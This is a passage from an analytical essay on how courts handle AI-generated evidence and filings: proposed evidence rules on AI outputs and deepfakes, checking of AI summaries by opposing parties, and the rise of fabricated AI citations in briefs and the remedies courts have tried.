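Two supporters, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties are already presenting AI outputs without experts, particularly in criminal cases. If they are right, waiting for more published decisions could leave more people facing evidence they can't properly challenge, because a defendant can't cross-examine a program the way he could question a human expert about her reasons.

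Critics doubt that the problem is common enough to need a new rule. One witness, whose written testimony is in a packet from U.S. Courts (2026), searched the case law and found no one trying to offer generative AI conclusions without an expert. The committee's rule would also cover other tools, such as facial recognition. Like the study of 901(b)(9), the search also leaves out the many disputes that never lead to a published opinion.

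The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The legal news site Above the Law reports that lawyers who bring class actions and lawyers who work for companies both objected to it at the first hearing. These groups are usually on opposite sides, so their objections probably reflect more than one kind of client's interests.

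Commenters also disagreed about how strict a rule should be. Some wanted an expert in every case. Others thought good validation studies could be enough, and that requiring an expert would make less sense as AI systems improve. The revised draft is a compromise, but judges could apply quite different standards for "exceptional circumstances".

Another approach, proposed by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin, is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If ChatGPT were a person, that testimony would usually be hearsay. The abstract of Bellin's article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

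Treating AI outputs as hearsay would cover simple factual statements that Rule 707 might miss, including many AI summaries. The committee regards hearsay as a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court. Bellin answers that the hearsay rules already admit some statements without cross-examination. Much would depend on whether exceptions written for human speakers could separate reliable AI outputs from unreliable ones.

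### Deepfakes and the autumn meeting

We have assumed so far that the recording is real. If someone fabricates a phone call and an AI system summarises it accurately, comparing the summary with the recording won't expose the fraud.

The committee has drafted a possible Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether generative AI fabricated an item of evidence. The party claiming fabrication would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it, so simply calling a video fake wouldn't be enough. If it did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

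The burden changes substantially. Testimony from a witness with knowledge usually meets the existing threshold, but the committee warns in its draft note that such a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine. The committee also tries to limit the "liar's dividend", researchers' term for the benefit dishonest people get when jurors come to distrust all recordings.

Deepfake challenges still seem rare in federal courts. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey in which 15 of 931 federal judges who responded (1.6%) reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey can't count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge told the researchers about a case in which a grand jury in Texas indicted a person after an informant supplied fabricated audiovisual material. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Nobody has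 established that AI produced the material, but the case shows that a false recording can lead to criminal charges before a court examines it.

The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn thinks courts already have the tools they need, according to Starling Lab's (2026) summary of her talk. Her position is easier to defend while challenges are this rare. The committee has also decided that an amendment isn't warranted for now, but it wants the draft ready because changing a federal rule takes years.

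The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and heard from a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. If she is right, courts will have to rely more on a file's history. The committee's reporter has proposed a list of grounds for suspicion that includes missing metadata, gaps in the record of who held a file, and the absence of the original when a party offers a copy. The best-evidence rule may therefore become more useful again, after decades in which good copying made it less useful.

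The meeting doesn't seem to have produced a published decision on either proposal. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Proposed Rule 901(c) remains a working draft. Even before the autumn, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* put the earliest possible date for Rule 707 at December 2029.

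### Checking by an opponent

Rule 1006 suggests a different way to design AI tools that summarise recordings. Most of the interfaces in earlier sections try to get a document checked by the person who wants it finished, such as a doctor writing notes or an officer filing a report, and that person has a reason to hurry. Under Rule 1006, the company that made the summary must make the recordings available to the contractor, who could lose the case if the summary is wrong, so the check doesn't depend on the company's diligence.

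Motive can raise both *o* and *d*. The contractor knows which calls matter to him and may remember what he said in them. He also has a reason to look for omissions, such as calls in which he warned customers about the risks. Source links in the summary wouldn't lead him to calls it left out, so he would need the full set of recordings and preferably a searchable transcript.

The contractor's lawyer, though, has a motive to point out only the errors that hurt his client. Suppose the summary contains 100 errors, of which 70 hurt the contractor and 30 hurt the company. The company's own review removes 20% of each kind, leaving 56 and 24. If the lawyer then catches 60% of the errors that hurt the contractor and doesn't mention the others, about 22 and 24 remain. The company has a reason to look harder for the 24 that hurt it. Together, the two sides have a motive to find any error that affects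 the result, but neither has much reason to correct one that harms a customer who isn't in court.

Some experimental evidence supports using an opponent. The human judges of science-fiction questions described earlier did better when two AI models argued against each other than when one argued alone. But a party needs skill as well as access, and a debate between two AI models over a short story is very different from a trial.

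A closer test would give lawyers a set of recordings and an AI summary of them with errors added on purpose. Researchers could assign some lawyers to the side that the errors hurt and ask others to review the summary neutrally, with the same time limit. If the first group caught many more errors, that would support giving the source to someone with a stake in the outcome. If both groups caught about the same share, time and skill would probably matter more than motive.

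The same idea could work outside court. A clinic could send each patient her draft note with links to the recording, and keep the audio until she has had a reasonable time to object. She would be well placed to notice if the note names the wrong side of her body or lists a symptom she never had, though less likely to notice a wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug. For police reports, the defendant's lawyer is the obvious person to receive the footage and any saved AI draft.

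### When nobody on the other side looks

#### Guilty pleas

These rules work best at trial, but most criminal cases never get that far. In *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), the US Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. A defendant may accept a plea deal after his lawyer has read the police report but before anyone has watched the footage.

The law doesn't guarantee that a defendant will see all the evidence before he makes a plea agreement. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose, before such an agreement, evidence that could discredit their witnesses. Local rules and prosecutors' own policies may give him access to more. But if an AI-drafted report wrongly records that he admitted throwing the first punch, the error may affect his plea offer and never come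 before a jury.

Most of the evidence rules, including the best-evidence rule, also don't apply when federal judges issue warrants, decide on bail or pass sentence. Police reports can strongly influence these decisions, and a judge may have to make them within hours.

#### Unequal resources

An AI system could summarise 200 hours of calls much faster than the contractor's lawyer could listen to them. At $200 an hour, listening to everything would cost the contractor $40,000, which may be more than the case is worth to him. The company would have met its duty to make the recordings available, even though the contractor could not afford to use them.

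Source links would reduce this imbalance. If the summary has 120 statements and each links to a 30-second clip, the lawyer can play all the clips in an hour. To look for omissions, she could use her own AI system to search the transcript for helpful calls, then check the ones it finds against the audio, though it may miss some. Courts could encourage such links by asking for timestamps whenever a party offers an AI summary under Rule 1006.

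#### People without lawyers

People without a lawyer may not know that they can ask for the recordings or object to a transcript. This is a serious problem because judges often admit evidence that nobody challenges. A tenant facing eviction could receive a fluent AI summary of her calls with the landlord and assume that the court has already checked it.

In such cases, a judge could ask someone independent to choose 60 statements at random from a long summary and compare them with the audio. If all 60 were right, the true share of wrong statements would probably be below 5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 30-second clips, the listening would take half an hour. This check wouldn't find a call that the summary left out, such as one in which the landlord promised to wait for the rent, so the tenant would still need the recordings and someone to help her search them.

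## Court filings and the duty to read what is cited

Legal briefs should be among the easiest AI-drafted documents to check. Their sources are mostly published judgments, so *r* is close to 1. Confirming that a cited case exists takes about a minute, and reading the relevant pages takes perhaps ten. Lawyers also have an explicit duty to check. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal trial court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes existing law supports her arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. Judges can fine lawyers who break the rule. But Rule 11 sets no method of checking, and a lawyer can usually file a brief without having opened any of the cases in it.

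### From *Mata v. Avianca* to judges' own orders

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief defending a passenger's injury claim. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database, the lawyers stood by the cases when the airline and the judge questioned them, and submitted supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for misleading the court after the problem came to light.

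The English High Court heard two such cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the other, 18 of 45 authorities didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also concluded that more guidance wouldn't be enough, and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make lawyers check their citations.

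Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced rulings after lawyers pointed out false quotations and other errors. They later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Wingate said a second clerk would review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order, apparently drafted by the winning side's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. An appeals court set the order aside.

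In November 2026 a New York state senator introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority. The bill would also cover materially false descriptions of real decisions (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

### The count and the missing rate

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started his database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, usually a false citation. He leaves out mere allegations, except in some cases where a court suspected AI use but didn't confirm it. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in May 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 in late November 2026, an eighteenfold increase in a year and a half.

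The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal AI, the database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably keep growing in the same way. Lee's (2026) British tracker, which includes suspected cases, was still growing quickly in the autumn. It went from 76 cases at the start of September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later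 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

None of these figures tells us how often AI-assisted filings contain invented law. For that we'd need

rate = AI-assisted filings with invented or misdescribed law / all AI-assisted filings.

The database undercounts the numerator because it omits errors that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention. The denominator is even harder to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to measure it from the complaints that open civil cases. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints that showed signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Complaints also tend to cite fewer cases than briefs do, so even a perfect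 count of AI-drafted complaints would only partly answer the question.

The number of briefs found to cite invented cases can rise even as the rate among AI-assisted briefs falls. Suppose lawyers use AI for 500 of the briefs a court receives in one year, and judges find invented cases in 10 of them. Two years later, lawyers use AI for 3,300 briefs, and judges find invented cases in 40. The count has quadrupled, but the rate has dropped from 2% to about 1.2%. If judges also got better at noticing invented cases, the true rate has fallen further.

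### What each remedy makes someone do

| Remedy | What someone has to do | Invented case | Real case, false description |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Nothing new | Caught if the lawyer looks it up | Caught if the lawyer reads it |
| Certification | Sign another statement | The same | The same |
| Link or attached copy | Find each case | Usually exposed | Not exposed |
| Automatic check by the court | Run a program on the brief | Exposed | Only false quotations exposed |
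| Fine or referral | Answer for the error afterwards | Punished if someone finds it | Punished if someone finds it |

#### Warnings and certifications

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, many of them arguing that existing rules already required accuracy. It dropped the proposal and only posted a reminder on its website. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and wrote that the problem was getting worse.

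Many other courts have chosen certification. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) counts at least 300 judges with AI orders or local rules, which require disclosure, certification or both. Florida's Supreme Court went further with a statewide rule that took effect on 15 June 2026 and requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately (Ambrogi, *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule*, 2026). Connecticut's judges have also required independent verification, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026) describes a similar proposal in Pennsylvania.

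From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit will require filers to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, lists possible penalties that include losing the affected argument or the whole appeal. As she describes it, the rule doesn't expressly cover a paraphrase that misstates a real case, though a lawyer's other duties cover that.

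A certification is an attestation, so a person can sign it without checking. Some judges ask for more. Yeary (2026), a lawyer who surveyed these orders, found that Judge Cronan in New York wants filers to describe in detail the steps they took to verify AI-generated material. Such a description is harder to fake than a standard sentence because the judge can ask about the steps. When the Fifth Circuit asked the lawyer in *Fletcher* how she had verified her brief, she gave no steps, and the court concluded that she had taken none.

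There is no good evidence on whether certifications work. Roberts, a lawyer, argues in the National Law Review that they have failed because cases kept rising as more judges adopted them. But AI use was rising too, and a judge who has issued such an order is presumably more likely to look for invented citations. The recent fall doesn't show that certifications work either, because the database count started to drop in the second quarter of 2026, before Florida's rule could have had much effect.

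#### Links and copies

Roberts proposes that courts require a working link from each citation to an official website or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tries to link to an invented case won't find it there. New York's commercial courts have been able to order such links since 2020. No court had formally adopted Roberts's broader rule by March 2026, according to Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*. However, eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks to Curb Fake AI Legal Cases* (2026) relayed a report that Illinois would be the first to do so.

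The proposal exempts people without lawyers unless a judge orders otherwise. They account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), so the rule would not apply to most of those cases by default. Law360 also quotes a legal ethics specialist who worries that small firms would struggle with the extra work, and a Stanford professor who points out that many links would lead to expensive databases.

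A second article, National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. Some judges already ask for copies when they have doubts. According to *Fake Case Citations Land Two Attorneys in Hot Water Over AI Misuse*, a Dallas appeals judge gave a lawyer ten days to produce four cases that neither the court nor the other side could find. But copies can also be fake, like the ones the lawyers produced in *Mata*. A link to an independent database is safer because the lawyer doesn't control what is on the page.

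Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, mistakenly included one of the invented opinions from *Mata*. The judge had attached the opinion, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library, the databases loaded its full text and linked the citations inside it, including some to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

#### Automatic checks

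A court could run the first part of the check itself. Software would extract each citation, look up its volume and page, and compare the name of the case it finds with the name in the brief. The comparison matters because an invented case can have a real case's citation, as *Varghese* did. The non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records, described in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Checking by the court would cover people without lawyers and wouldn't depend on anyone's diligence. However, there seem to be no published results from a court that checks every incoming brief this way.

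#### Fines and other penalties

Penalties have become harsher. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers over nonexistent cases and false quotations, which were later defended as typos. Clients can suffer too. A New York judge ended a trademark case by ruling against a company because its lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*.

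The size of a penalty often depends on what the lawyer does after someone finds the error. The Fifth Circuit said it would probably have been more lenient in *Fletcher* if the lawyer had been candid. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit errors, but it also weakens the penalty for not reading the cases. Professional discipline also doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York state judges weren't imposing large fines on them.

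### Real cases that don't say what the brief claims

Linking citations immediately exposes invented cases, which have nothing to link to, but a working link doesn't show that a brief describes a real case accurately. For example, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) considered a motion that attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real decision, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. The decision doesn't contain that sentence, and it concerned a request for an arrest warrant.

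The 21 errors the court listed in *Fletcher* show how much each kind of check might catch. Nineteen concerned what a real judgment said or decided. The other two misstated an opponent's brief and the history of the case.

| Check on the 19 errors about judgments | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 0 |
| Do the quoted words appear in it? | 15 |
| Does it support the statement? | All 19, if the reader is careful |

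One of the four errors that only a reader could catch cites *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a penalty that the court upheld. A lawyer would have to read the result to catch this, since the judgment concerns the right subject and contains many of the right words. Elrod writes that false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases are now a common form of the problem. If so, links and automatic lookups will catch a shrinking share of the errors.

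A lawyer can also defeat the quotation check by accident. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations. Brinsa recounts that the lawyer responsible filed a corrected version the next day, in which he had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. A program that compared quotations with the judgments would have found fewer errors in the new version, even though the brief described the law no more accurately.

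That lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. The judge fined him $2,500 but excused the firm because of its precautions.

The time it takes to read cases probably explains some of these failures. At the rates above, a lawyer could look up 30 cases in half an hour but would need five hours to read the relevant pages. A lawyer who uses AI to save time has little reason to spend those hours reading unless she expects to find a mistake.

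### Failure of the duty, or success of the court

These cases suggest that a duty to check isn't enough to make lawyers check. The lawyers in them knew or should have known the rule, and many must also have heard about *Mata*. Some didn't check even after an opponent had caught them. In a New York mortgage case that NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes, the other side's lawyer found six nonexistent cases in an appeal brief. The lawyer who filed it admitted "a serious error" in the reply but cited more nonexistent cases, and the papers eventually contained 23 fake citations. Money isn't enough to prevent the problem either. Above the Law reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American firms, had to write an emergency letter to a court about invented citations in its own brief.

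Charlotin's database may also show that checking works, since somebody caught every case in it. Opponents have a motive to read each other's authorities, which makes briefs a good test of the adversarial checking discussed in the previous section. The fake *Varghese* decision also hasn't spread through the law. According to UNC Law Library, only one other court had cited it by June 2026, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, as an example of an invented case. This is mildly reassuring, but *Varghese* is probably the most famous fake case in the world, and an obscure one might spread further.

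Opposing lawyers don't always catch invented citations. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed authorities that AI had invented. FindLaw reports that the judge disqualified all four lawyers. In the Georgia divorce case, the judge missed the invented authorities and signed an order that included them. Catching errors also costs money, which the side that didn't make them often has to pay up front.

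The database can't show which reading is closer to the truth, because it contains only the errors that the second check caught. But the sources are public, so researchers could find out. They could take a random sample of briefs, look up every citation, and have lawyers read a smaller sample of the cited cases. They could then count how many of the errors had drawn an objection from the opponent or the judge. If most had, the courts would be catching what lawyers miss, at some burden to everyone else, but if few had, the 2,334 known cases would be a small part of the problem. The sample should include briefs from before 2022, since lawyers misdescribed cases long before they used AI.
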